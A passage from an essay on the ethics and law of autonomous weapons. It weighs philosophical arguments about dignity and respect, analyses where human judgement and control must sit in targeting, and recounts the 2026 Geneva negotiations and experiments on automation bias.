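Another of Sparrow's arguments applies even if the weapon is only a tool. Mutilating the enemy's dead causes no suffering, but soldiers may not do it because it expresses contempt for the dead. What counts as mutilation varies between societies and periods, but the duty to respect the dead is much more stable. Nagel also accepted that respect is partly a matter of convention. Sparrow argues that if most people think sending a robot to kill someone treats him like vermin, then doing so expresses that contempt, whatever the officer who sends it privately feels. He concludes that a treaty could rightly ban these weapons as evil in themselves.

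Sparrow uses this to answer the objection that autonomy changes nothing for the victim because the warhead is the same. He replies that the officer's means of killing is the whole system, including how it chooses targets. In his rejoinder to Jenkins and Purves, *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), he adds that the category of evil weapons cannot rest on the rule of distinction. Even anti-personnel mines can comply with that rule if an army marks them and fences civilians out. If they could not, the rule would already forbid them and the category would add nothing.

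Sparrow's argument relies on a convention that could change. He concedes that if the campaign for a ban fails, people may get used to autonomous weapons, as they did to artillery and submarines, and his argument would then no longer hold. The convention already looks fragile. Many survey respondents accepted autonomous weapons after reading that the weapons misidentified fewer targets, which suggests they did not think being killed by a robot was an insult to the soldier. And a general dislike of a weapon is a weak reason to refuse it if the alternative kills more people. Sparrow calls the case much weaker than critics might prefer, though he thinks it is enough for a treaty.

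### Dignity and being reduced to data

Campaigners more often appeal to dignity. Christof Heyns, a South African jurist who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, set out the argument in *Autonomous Weapons in Armed Conflict and the Right to a Dignified Life* (2017). Heyns thought that a weapon outside meaningful human control reduces its target to an object. It processes him as data that may or may not match a profile, and nobody considers whether there is an alternative to killing him. He also has no one to appeal to, whereas a person facing a soldier can at least hope that the soldier will see him as a fellow human being and hold his fire. Heyns thought greater accuracy would not solve this, because a machine with no morality and no life to lose cannot treat the decision with the seriousness it requires.

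Dieter Birnbacher, a German philosopher, replied to arguments of this type in *Are Autonomous Weapons Systems a Threat to Human Dignity?* (2016). He warned that people invoke dignity so freely that the word loses its force, and wanted to reserve it for grave violations of the basic rights of actual individuals, such as humiliation or extreme suffering. Civilians who live in constant fear of air attack may suffer such a violation, but they suffer it just as much if the aircraft have pilots.

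In *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey (2018) similarly advises critics of these weapons not to rely on dignity alone. She accepts that the weapons offend against dignity in several ways, but argues that other weapons and technologies do too, and that the word "dignity" has several meanings.

Artillery leaves no more room for mercy than autonomous weapons do, and people can be reduced to data without autonomous weapons too. An officer who approves a name from a computer's list may know nothing about the man except what is on the screen. The Strategy Bridge holds that people who act on such a system's output still show respect, to the extent that they make the decision to kill. This gives too much credit to an officer who approves the name without checking anything.

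Heyns's argument is much more convincing for policing than for war. Human rights law allows police to kill only when they have no other way to protect life, so an officer has to consider the individual in front of him and the alternatives to shooting. A police robot that killed people because they matched a profile would plainly deny them that consideration. In war, soldiers may kill enemy combatants because of their status, without considering each one separately. If Heyns's demand extends to the battlefield, then the soldiers in the trench were also entitled to individual consideration, and the gunner violated their dignity too.

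### Killing for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argue in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* that nobody can codify moral judgement. They also object that fighting justly requires acting for the right reasons, and that a machine cannot do so. Augustine and Aquinas cared about a soldier's motives as well as his deeds, and just war theory still requires rulers to have a right intention.

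Purves and colleagues imagine a soldier who joins the army because he hates people of the enemy's race, but obeys every rule and kills only lawful targets. Most people would object to sending him, even though a decent soldier would have killed the same people. A sociopath who follows the rules but cannot grasp why killing matters is also troubling. Like the sociopath, an autonomous weapon cannot act for moral reasons, because it has no beliefs or desires.

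Purves and Jenkins later found a weakness in their own argument. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* (Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, 2020) points out that a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern with motives would be a reason to replace them with machines.

In the original paper, Purves and colleagues also accept that their objection applies to a mine that can tell soldiers from children but not to an ordinary mine, because only the first chooses whom to kill. They do not conclude that armies should prefer ordinary mines, because they think a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh the objection. Even so, it is hard to believe that giving a mine the ability to spare children also gives it a new moral fault.

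Someone does act for a reason when a munition kills. The commander launches it to protect a helicopter full of wounded soldiers, which may be a very good reason. We can judge the sociopath's attitude to the killing because he is a person, whereas an artillery shell has no motives to judge. In *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?* (2017), the philosopher Susanne Burri examined four arguments for condemning machine targeting and concluded that none shows a targeting decision to be wrong merely because a machine made it.

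### A permission that soldiers give only to each other

Skerker and colleagues think the disrespect has a different source, in the equality of soldiers that Walzer defends. Normally, people have a duty not to kill anyone, including soldiers. They argue that in war, each side's soldiers can be modelled as releasing the other side's from this duty. Both sides need their armies for protection, no authority can say whose cause is just, and shared rules spare everyone needless suffering. Soldiers accept this arrangement when they take on the role, even though they do not sign anything.

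On this account, a soldier can give permission to kill him only to someone who can bear duties, because the permission comes with limits that its holder must understand as moral. Skerker and colleagues think that understanding the value of a life requires having projects of one's own and knowing that one will die. A machine has neither, so no soldier has given it permission to kill him, and an officer cannot pass his own permission on to it. Launching the weapon therefore goes beyond what the enemy soldier has permitted and wrongs him, however accurate the weapon is.

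They compare the officer to an accountant whose client has let him see her financial records. Her permission does not entitle him to send them to another firm. They also say that an army would wrong its enemies by sending trained dogs, children or sadistic killers against them. Artillery and missiles do not raise the problem, because a person does the targeting. A missile officer on a submarine never sees his victims but can still feel the seriousness of what he is doing.

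Critics can pose a dilemma. If the weapon is too simple to follow the rules of war, it is only a tool, and the officer does the killing. If it is sophisticated enough to follow them, perhaps it understands them, and then soldiers could give it permission too. Skerker and colleagues accept the point about simple weapons, which seems to exempt the munition that hunts radars. They answer that a sophisticated machine could follow the rules better than soldiers without any moral understanding, merely by making fewer mistakes about the facts and fewer slips in acting on them.

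This explains how a machine could be accurate without being a moral agent, but not why greater accuracy should turn a weapon from a tool into something the officer has delegated the killing to. Similarly, an accountant who runs a client's records through tax software has not shown them to anyone, however good the software is.

The idea of an arrangement between soldiers also creates a difficulty, because soldiers who accept its rules for their own benefit might well agree to let enemy officers use a machine that was less likely than a frightened infantryman to kill them after they surrendered. They would be giving permission to the officers, who can bear duties, and the permission would cover the means the officers use.

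The argument also offers little to revisionists such as McMahan, who deny that both sides have an equal right to kill. Skerker and colleagues do not claim to refute them, and they leave aside the difficult question of how conscripts come to accept the arrangement. They aim partly to explain why people find killing by robot repugnant, and they take no position on whether the objection outweighs the lives autonomous weapons might save.

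Linda Eggert's *Autonomised Harming* (2023) discusses a related problem that applies to self-driving cars as well as weapons. Philosophers usually explain when harming someone is permissible in terms of the rights and duties of those involved, but an artificial system has neither. If the machine is a tool, its lack of duties matters no more than a rifle's. The problem becomes serious only as machines take over decisions that officers used to make. In *Robots and Respect Revisited*, Sparrow has since turned from autonomous weapons to autonomous military operations.

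### War without risk

The American legal scholar Paul Kahn drew a different conclusion from the equality of soldiers in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002). NATO had bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 over Kosovo without losing anyone to enemy fire. Kahn argued that soldiers may kill each other, although many are conscripts who have done nothing to deserve death, because each side exposes the other to danger. A state naturally wants to remove the danger to its own troops, but the closer it comes to doing so, the weaker their right to kill becomes. In his view, a side that faces no risk is acting more like a police force, which may use force only against people who are individually guilty or dangerous.

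Sparrow draws on Kahn to make a related point about wars to protect civilians in another country. A government that will not risk any of its soldiers, but exposes the people it says it is rescuing to greater danger, implies that its soldiers' lives are worth more. But Sparrow notes that such worries apply to long-distance warfare in general.

If Kahn's argument applies to each encounter separately, it rules out too much. A sniper may fire at a target who cannot hit back, and a general does not have to move his guns closer to give the enemy a fairer chance. Someone who endangers others may be a legitimate target even if his attacker is safe. The radar crew, for example, can kill everyone in the helicopter, although they cannot hurt the commander who launches the munition.

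Kahn's argument is stronger if one side fights almost entirely with machines and the enemy can no longer harm its soldiers or anyone else. Walzer allows soldiers to kill one another because each is dangerous. In this case that reason weakens, and the requirement of minimal force favours capture. Heyns's demand for individual consideration also becomes more plausible, because the situation is close to policing. However, the duty to show such restraint comes from the enemy's inability to do harm, so it would be the same if the side with the advantage used remotely piloted aircraft.

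### What an army owes to civilians

Nagel's demand to aim at a person "as a subject" concerns what attackers do to people intentionally. Nobody aimed at the passengers on the bus, so the commander did not treat them as enemies. He owed them care, which meant taking their lives seriously when he chose the road, the hour and the weapon.

Skerker and colleagues think civilians accept the risk of dying in a lawful attack only if someone who understands the value of human life weighs that risk with proper reluctance. They argue that a machine and a person who accept the same number of civilian deaths and make the same attack are not performing the same action. But the commander can weigh those deaths with that reluctance before launch. Their argument is a reason not to let a weapon set its own limit on civilian harm, and proportionality already gives good reason not to do that.

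Jenkins and Purves suggest that sending machines is consistent with respect if sending soldiers would be permissible and the machines would probably kill fewer civilians. Sparrow replies that a soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse himself by pointing out that others kill three. He also argues that if villagers say they would rather face robots than undisciplined young soldiers, their preference is not real consent, because they are choosing between two threats they never agreed to.

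Both points are correct, but neither is a reason to choose the weapon that kills more people. An army that takes every reasonable care will still make some mistakes, and the duty of precaution requires it to compare the risks of the means available. The villagers' preference does not make the attack just, but if the attack will happen anyway, respecting them includes taking their preference into account.

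Suppose a military could attack a base with either piloted aircraft or autonomous weapons. Both would kill the same 30 enemy soldiers, but the aircraft would probably also kill ten civilians, and the autonomous weapons five. Someone who insists on the aircraft out of respect for the soldiers would have to tell the families of the five additional civilians that their relatives died so that the soldiers could be killed more respectfully. It is hard to imagine that reason satisfying the families under any version of Nagel's test.

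### People and objects as targets

Weapons aimed at objects also kill people. A munition that targets warships might kill 200 sailors, many more than a munition that targets riflemen would. So the number of deaths cannot justify the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

Nagel's principle gives the objection a better basis. A radar or warship makes its crew dangerous, so a weapon that searches for radars or warships is directed at the threat. A weapon that searches for human bodies by their heat and shape selects its victims by features they would have even in peacetime. It attacks them as human beings rather than as soldiers, even if everyone in the area is a soldier, and the comparison with vermin is hard to resist. Selecting targets by a profile such as "male of military age" has the same fault.

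This objection does not condemn every autonomous weapon used against people. A machine that fired only at someone aiming a gun at a patrol would be responding to the same kind of threat that justified the shots at Nagel's grenade thrower. The reason for firing would be what the victim was doing, and the person who set the weapon to look for that behaviour would have had that reason in mind. Choosing a particular victim does not guarantee respect either. If an officer sends a drone to find and kill one general by recognising his face, somebody has decided that this man should die, but many people would find that drone more sinister than one that searches for and attacks radars.

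A commander can therefore give the radar crew a reason that he settled on before launch and that will almost certainly be true of them when the munition arrives. He can rarely do this for a man with a rifle in a village. Whether "you were fighting us" is true of that man depends on what he is doing in the last few seconds before the strike, so a person or a machine has to check then.

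## Where in the chain of command a human must judge

Before launch, a commander can judge whether an enemy radar crew is a legitimate target, but often can't judge whether a man with a rifle in a village is one. Armies, lawyers and diplomats have tried to turn this difference into rules about who must decide and when. A rule could require a human to approve each strike. It could let the weapon attack on its own while a human supervises and can stop it. Or it could let a commander set the type of target, the area and the time beforehand, and let the weapon choose and attack targets within those limits.

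### Approving, supervising and setting limits

In practice, the boundaries between these roles are not sharp. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), Noel Sharkey distinguishes five levels of control. At the first, a person thinks about a target before starting any attack. At the second, software lists possible targets and a person chooses among them. At the third, software chooses one target and a person approves it. At the fourth, the person has only a short time to veto the strike, and at the fifth, no person is involved. Sharkey rejects the last three. He objects to the third because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept what a computer proposes.

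The table compares what a person can know and prevent in each of the three main roles.

| Human's role | What the human can know | What the human can prevent | If the radio link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each strike | How the target and its surroundings look just before the attack | Any strike that looks wrong on the screen | The weapon holds its fire |
| Supervises and can stop the weapon | The same, while watching that weapon | A strike noticed in time | The weapon attacks, unless its designers made it stop |
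| Sets target type, area and time | Who is usually there, and who was there at the last check | Strikes outside the limits, if the weapon works | The weapon carries on as planned |

Approval and a veto lead to opposite mistakes if the operator is distracted. Suppose one person oversees ten munitions and looks away for 20 seconds. If each dive needs approval, the munitions wait and a radar may escape. If the operator has only a veto, a munition may dive at something it should have spared. When an army replaces approval with a veto, an operator's inattention therefore endangers whoever is near the target instead of the army's own mission.

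Sometimes there is no time for a person to approve each shot. A missile flying at 800 metres per second covers 16 km in 20 seconds, and a warship's crew may have to fire at several at once. Requiring approval in that situation would protect few civilians, since hardly anything harmless flies at a ship that fast, and it might get the crew killed. The case for firing without approval is much weaker for a munition that circles for hours over a village, because a person usually has time to look at the target first.

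A person who sets limits beforehand knows the least about the particular strike but often has the most time to think. A planner with two days can find out that refugees have moved into a school, while an operator with 15 seconds of video sees only its roof. So a person who judges later knows more about who is visible at that moment, but may know less about almost everything else.

People can also control the surroundings of an attack. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, and the ICRC studied what type and degree of human control armies need in practice (SIPRI, 2020). They grouped the measures into limits on how the weapon is used, control of the environment and supervision of the weapon. Controlling the environment includes fencing off an area or warning people to leave. The army in the bus example tried this by closing the road, but the measure failed because the driver had not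 heard about the closure.

### The duty to call off an attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify the target and choose the least harmful means. It also requires an attack to be cancelled if it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful or that the harm would be excessive, but it doesn't specify who must cancel it. The ICRC's 1987 commentary applies this duty above all to the people carrying out the attack, because they may see what the planners could not.

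But something can become apparent only to someone who can notice it. If an army launches a munition that sends nothing back, no one may learn that a family has come home, and the army could claim that the duty never arose. Article 57 weakens this excuse because it also requires constant care to spare civilians. A commander who can choose between a munition with a working video link and one without needs a good reason to choose the one without.

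According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Norway's delegate argued in the last week of the Geneva talks that a judgement made before activation is sometimes but not always enough. She relied on the duty of constant care, saying that the law requires people to reassess as circumstances change. Responding to a related proposal, Finland's delegate said that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can abort the attack. She added that an autonomous weapon can itself break off an attack after a human no longer can.

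Both delegates have a point. The Harpy abandons its dive if the radar stops emitting, which a shell cannot do. But a machine can abort an attack only for reasons that someone anticipated and that its sensors can detect. In the rescue flight example, a staff officer at headquarters knew about the cancellation, while a drone operator might have been the only person who could see the family's car outside the house. Neither alone knew enough to judge proportionality. The army needs someone who receives both reports and can still send commands to the weapon, or a weapon that aborts its attack if the reports stop arriving.

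A human with full control of a weapon can also recognize a danger to civilians too late to prevent it. On 12 April 1999 an American crew steered a missile by video onto a railway bridge at Grdelica, in Serbia. A passenger train came into view when the missile was almost there, and the crew could not turn it away. They fired a second missile at the other end of the bridge and hit the train again. At least ten people died. A committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslav tribunal found no basis for investigating the first strike. Its members disagreed about whether the second was reckless, but recommended against investigating it too.

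The crew steered the first missile to the end, but this did not protect the passengers. Their best chance to prevent harm came between the two missiles, when they had learned something new and had not yet acted on it. For a weapon that can attack several times, a pause like this between attacks matters more than having someone watch each dive.

### How quickly a check goes out of date

Suppose the commander has checked that nobody is within the warhead's reach around a particular target. Civilians enter that area at random, twice an hour on average. If *r* is the average number of entries per hour and *t* is the time in hours since the check, the chance that no one has entered is *e*⁻ʳᵗ. That chance is 72 percent after ten minutes, 50 percent after 21 minutes, 14 percent after an hour, and about one in nine million after eight hours, so the commander can't rely on a morning check in the afternoon.

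To be 95 percent sure that the area was still empty, the commander would have to strike within about a minute and a half. If he had checked ten such places, the chance that all ten were still empty after ten minutes would be only 4 percent. On a remote ridge where someone passes once a day on average, the chance that nobody has come after eight hours is still 72 percent. A single time limit for every autonomous weapon would therefore be too strict in some places and far too lax in others.

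Repeating the check helps a great deal. If someone checks every ten minutes and the munition finds its target at a random moment between checks, the chance that no one has entered the area since the last check averages 85 percent. With hourly checks, it averages 43 percent. The person checking must be able to stop the strike if the area is no longer empty, but does not have to approve the strike.

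Real people don't arrive at random. Children leave school at a known hour, and families flee shelling together. An officer can improve on the formula if he knows these patterns and do much worse if he ignores them. A civilian who enters the area may also survive, because he may leave again or the munition may find nothing to attack. Still, the calculation shows why time limits belong among the moral conditions for using an autonomous weapon, since the commander's evidence about the people nearby loses value at a rate he can estimate before he launches.

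### One attack or many

The law requires people to judge each attack, so the number of judgements required depends on how much fighting counts as one attack. If launching a munition for an hour is a single attack, the commander must judge it once. But if a government could call a month of patrols by a thousand munitions one attack, a single judgement at headquarters would cover every death in it.

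Article 36 (2016), a British campaign group named after the Protocol's rule on reviewing new weapons, feared that armies would stretch the meaning of "an attack" until the human legal judgement attached to it meant nothing. To prevent this, it proposed predictable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely judgement with the chance to intervene, and accountability.

Article 51(5)(a) of the Protocol already sets one limit on how far a single judgement can stretch. It prohibits a bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town as if they were one. The drafters had the carpet bombing of cities in mind, but the rule also fits a swarm of munitions. Ten radars spread through a town are ten objectives, and a commander may not judge the town as a whole and leave the rest to the munitions. The rule would not apply in open desert, where a single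 judgement about ten radars is much easier to defend.

How senior the person should be depends on the decision. A general knows more about the purpose of the campaign, while a battery commander knows more about the road beside the target. The general can reasonably decide which types of target the weapon may attack at all and what failure rate the army will accept. But a judgement about the civilians on that road has to come from someone with recent information about it, usually someone lower down.

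### Meaningful human control

Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, derive it from two premises. The first is that people broadly reject a machine that applies force with no human control. The second is that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding what is going on, does not really control the weapon either. The campaigners wanted the word "meaningful" because of this second premise, which implies that a person who approves every strike may still lack meaningful control.

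The best-known philosophical account is Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). It adapts John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, on which people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. The paper sets two conditions for meaningful human control.

The first condition, which they call tracking, requires the whole system (the weapon and the people and procedures around it) to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. If a reason to hold fire appears, the system's behaviour must change. It doesn't matter how many layers of software lie between the person and the effect.

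The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may justly blame them for those effects.

The munition that searched for eight hours failed the tracking condition at three o'clock, when it dived even though the main reason for the attack had gone. It would have passed if it had had an expiry time and a working means of recall. On this account, being in the loop is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. An operator who approves strikes without knowing how the software chose the targets may fail the tracing condition, while a commander who understands the weapon and launches it within narrow limits can satisfy it.

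The tracking condition also has the odd result that "control" partly means behaving well. The Russian drone that attacked the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia seems to have responded very well to what its makers wanted. It fails the condition only because the relevant moral reasons include the safety of the civilians there. It may be clearer to say that Russia controlled the drone and used it wrongly.

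The tracing condition is too easy to satisfy if one person anywhere in the system is enough. An engineer may understand the munition's software perfectly, and the officer who launches it may know the village, but neither has the other's knowledge. Their knowledge is useful only if the engineer tells the officer which objects the munition confuses with radars, so that the officer can ask whether the village contains any.

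Devitt proposed advance control directives as a way to put such knowledge together before launch. They are designed for operations too fast for a person to follow, or too slow for anyone to stay alert throughout. For the radar munition, a directive could name the type of radar, the square, the hour the search ends and the number of dives allowed. It would also state what the munition must do if it loses contact.

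An autonomous weapon's instructions are like a medical directive in that both take effect when the person who wrote them can no longer decide. But a doctor who faces an unforeseen case can ask the family what the patient would have wanted, whereas a munition cannot ask anyone what its commander would have wanted. Instructions that make the weapon stop in situations they do not cover are therefore more useful than instructions that try to cover every situation.

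### What the Pentagon and the Red Cross require

The United States has avoided the phrase "meaningful human control". Both versions of Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023, instead require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have explained that "appropriate" varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgement about the use of force is not the same as manual control. A commander can exercise that judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

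The directive also requires an autonomous weapon to complete its attacks within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or ask an operator before continuing. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. Some need no approval, including weapons that defend a base or ship against sudden or massed attacks while an operator supervises them. The deputy secretary can waive the approvals when there is an urgent military need.

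The directive sets no minimum for human judgement. It does not limit how long a weapon may search or require a human to judge each attack, and the department itself decides what is appropriate. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that the department should adopt meaningful human control over artificial intelligence. The practical difference between judgement and control may be small for a careful commander. It appears when he makes a sound judgement before launch but cannot act on what he learns later, because he no longer controls the weapon.

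The ICRC's position is closer to the Pentagon's than its campaign for a treaty might suggest. Its delegate told the September talks that the law requires humans to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. Controlling the effects means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. The ICRC regards this requirement as existing law.

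Unlike the Pentagon, the ICRC also wants fixed limits. In an August 2026 working paper, the ICRC (2026) asked states to keep every element of the draft they were considering, to add its ban on weapons that target people and its restriction of targets to objects that are military by nature, and to negotiate a treaty in 2027. It also wants to prohibit weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict.

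The ICRC's delegate justified the restriction by how long a target stays a military objective. A house is a military objective only while soldiers use it, and they may leave during the hour that a munition spends searching. A tank or a military radar remains a military objective. Restricting the weapon to such objects therefore makes a judgement before launch less likely to be out of date when the weapon strikes. As the rescue flight shows, however, the restriction does not keep the judgement about proportionality up to date.

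### How the Geneva text changed

In its draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS provisionally agreed that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep the use and effects of these weapons within international law. The measures it listed would require a human in a responsible chain of command to assess the legal obligations, with "due regard for ethical considerations", and users to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. They would also bar a weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, and require either that people be able to deactivate it in time or that it destroy or disable itself.

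Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks, reported that the drafters had moved the phrase about judgement and control from the section on existing law to the section on specific rules for autonomous weapons. This gave states that wanted no new rules a reason to object.

During the last week of talks, which began on 31 August 2026, the chair proposed reversing the words to "control and human judgment". Israel's delegate supported the change. He said people could easily read the original phrase as requiring human control throughout a weapon's operation, although a human could exercise judgment through the weapon's design, the mission plan and the decision to activate it. The British delegate said human mechanisms were only one part of the controls an army might need.

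Pakistan's delegate objected that if the text put "human" before "judgment" but not before "control", someone could conclude that a machine may control itself. The objection had substance, since Finland's delegate spoke that same afternoon of the "self-control of the system" as something that could abort an attack. China also preferred the original order.

The chair had also added a sentence allowing humans to exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determine from the attack's anticipated effects that it will comply with the law. Israel feared that this would require a human determination for each use, which it said the law does not demand. Norway and Pakistan feared instead that one determination before activation would always be enough. Pakistan's delegate pointed out that a commander could make that determination carefully and in good faith and still have no means of restraining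 the weapon afterwards.

Ireland proposed requiring people to keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore's delegate answered that this implied constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy and be impossible for air defences that have only seconds to respond. Norway read the Irish wording less strictly, to mean that if the law requires a judgement at some point, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that point.

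Norway's reading is the most convincing, because it follows from the duty to cancel and does not require anyone to watch the weapon constantly. The commander who learns at noon that the rescue flight has been called off needs some way to act on that news. A ship's crew under missile attack has no later judgement to make, so they need do nothing more to meet the requirement.

On 3 September the chair also removed a paragraph telling states not to make, acquire or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. According to that day's United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it belongs in treaties, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have.

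The group adopted its final report by consensus on 5 September. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The following week the chair summarised it for the states preparing the November conference, in a statement included in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. He said the report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, and specifies how people exercise them. Italy's delegate added that people may exercise them directly or indirectly.

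Human Rights Watch welcomed this but pointed out that the report no longer refers to ethical considerations, the design and development of the weapons, or their predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for the removals. It also said that the report now covers only humanitarian law. The chair's phrase, "international law applicable in armed conflict", is a little wider. Norway's delegate had understood similar American wording to include human rights law where it applies in war.

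The deleted words about ethics were the December draft's only explicit request that a human consider anything beyond the law. Without them, an officer can follow the report without asking whether he could capture the enemy instead of killing him, unless the law requires it. The phrase was too vague to settle such a case, but an officer who did ask could have cited it.

### How governments read the result

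Each government described the adopted text in a way that fitted its existing policy. The American delegate praised the paragraphs on control and human judgement as "critical advances" and wanted further work on how existing law applies. Pakistan's delegate said that the United States had proposed during the negotiations that people carry out their judgements through direct or indirect control, including steps they take before using the weapon. The proposal matches Directive 3000.09.

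Russia's delegate called human control an important means of complying with humanitarian law, but said states should decide its forms and methods themselves. On that reading, the text requires little that another state could check.

According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said just before the report was adopted that it does not regard the references to control and human judgement as a new legal standard, or as requiring constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also said that the text allows autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has already authorised.

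Supporters of a treaty accepted the report as a minimum. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama's delegate regretted the absence of practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control, and of the reference to ethics. In its address to the talks, Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked delegates to put the word "human" before both "judgment" and "control". After the adoption, it described the report as affirming "human control and judgment", restoring the adjective as it had requested.

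All of these readings require some human judgement, and even Russia accepts human control. They differ over whether a human who judged properly before launch must still be able to change their mind and intervene afterwards. This disagreement matters far more to the people in the target area than the order of two nouns, which the diplomats spent much of their last week discussing.

### The vote and the mandate

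On 29 October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. According to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, 163 states voted in favour. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. Earlier that month the United States had proposed spending five years on an instrument that would not be legally binding. The ICRC and campaigners wanted the work finished in one year.

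The vote pressured the opponents but could not bind them, and any one of the CCW's 128 parties can block a decision in Geneva. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that when the parties met there in November, some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate". The conference settled on "develop".

The expert group now has until 2028 to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. Anews quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying a binding agreement is "still open". The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one immediately, and the Holy See has called for a moratorium.

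The experts could start with two limits that people set before launch. The first is a limit on the number of attacks a weapon may make on its own, which the chair's September draft left out, although Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked him to restore it. Norway's delegate explained that such a limit makes the weapon stop until someone authorises it again, which creates a pause like the one the crew at Grdelica failed to use. The second is a limit on how far a weapon may change its own mission parameters, which France's delegate said after the adoption that states still had to work on. A commander who sends a munition into one square until noon has made a judgement only about the people in that square during those hours, so if the munition can extend the area or the time, it could attack people he never considered.

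## How well humans judge when a machine proposes the target

Approving each strike keeps a person closer to the killing than any other role does, and it is what most people mean when they say that a human must decide. But it protects civilians only if the person approving would refuse a bad proposal. Decision-support systems can now propose targets faster than staffs used to find them, so it matters a great deal whether officers actually refuse bad ones.

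### How approval becomes a formality

Suppose an analyst has to approve or reject a man as a target. Her screen shows his name, photograph and address, with a score of 87 out of 100 for belonging to an armed group. She may rely on the machine more than its record warrants, a tendency called automation bias. She might then approve a wrong proposal, or miss a danger because the machine didn't flag it.

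A more accurate machine can make this bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more such errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. If 99 of the last 100 proposals were right, the analyst has little reason to look for a fault in the next one and little practice at finding faults.

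Time pressure has a similar effect even on a sceptical analyst. Ten analysts who each review proposals for six hours a day have 60 hours between them. If the system makes 50 proposals a day, they can spend 72 minutes on each, but if it makes 1,000, they have less than four minutes. A fighter pilot may have only seconds. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a pilot who supervises a drone, has to choose from its list of targets, and might not notice in the rush that one of them is a civilian aircraft.

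Even with plenty of time, an analyst cannot check a proposed target if everything on her screen comes from the system that proposed it. If the targeted man moved house last month and the database still has his old address, the map, summary and score will all agree but be wrong. According to the NZ Herald, Israeli intelligence reports to senior leaders did not indicate how the intelligence was derived. A commander who receives two such reports may think one confirms the other even if both came from the same software.

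People also make the opposite mistake, known as algorithm aversion, of rejecting a machine's advice when it is better than their own judgement. Rejecting a correct warning that a building is full of civilians can kill as many people as accepting a false report that it is empty.

### Experiments with the public

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024). Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using features such as wing shape. After five practice rounds, they had ten test rounds, with seven or ten seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either an algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively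 tested or still in testing.

Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds in which they received advice from the algorithm. The estimated chance of switching was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a little more, and 16 percent for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI seems to make people trust the algorithm more, while further knowledge seems to make them more careful. Switching was not always a mistake, since some of the advice was correct.

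*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reported more alarming results. Participants in a simulated drone operation saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. After they answered, a robot that had warned them it could be wrong agreed or disagreed at random. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

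In both experiments, the researchers reminded all participants that mistakes could kill children. When the robot disagreed, the 135 participants in the first experiment reversed their judgement in 58 percent of cases, and the 423 in the second did so in 67 percent. In the first experiment, 72 percent of initial answers were right, compared with 54 percent of final answers when the robot had disagreed. In the second, accuracy fell from 65 to 41 percent.

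Holbrook and colleagues did not try to reproduce real military procedure, and their participants were not soldiers. The image also gave no clue to the right answer, so participants could check the robot's assessment only against a brief memory. The experiment is therefore quite a good model of an analyst who has no independent evidence, but not of a well-run targeting cell.

### Experiments with cadets and soldiers

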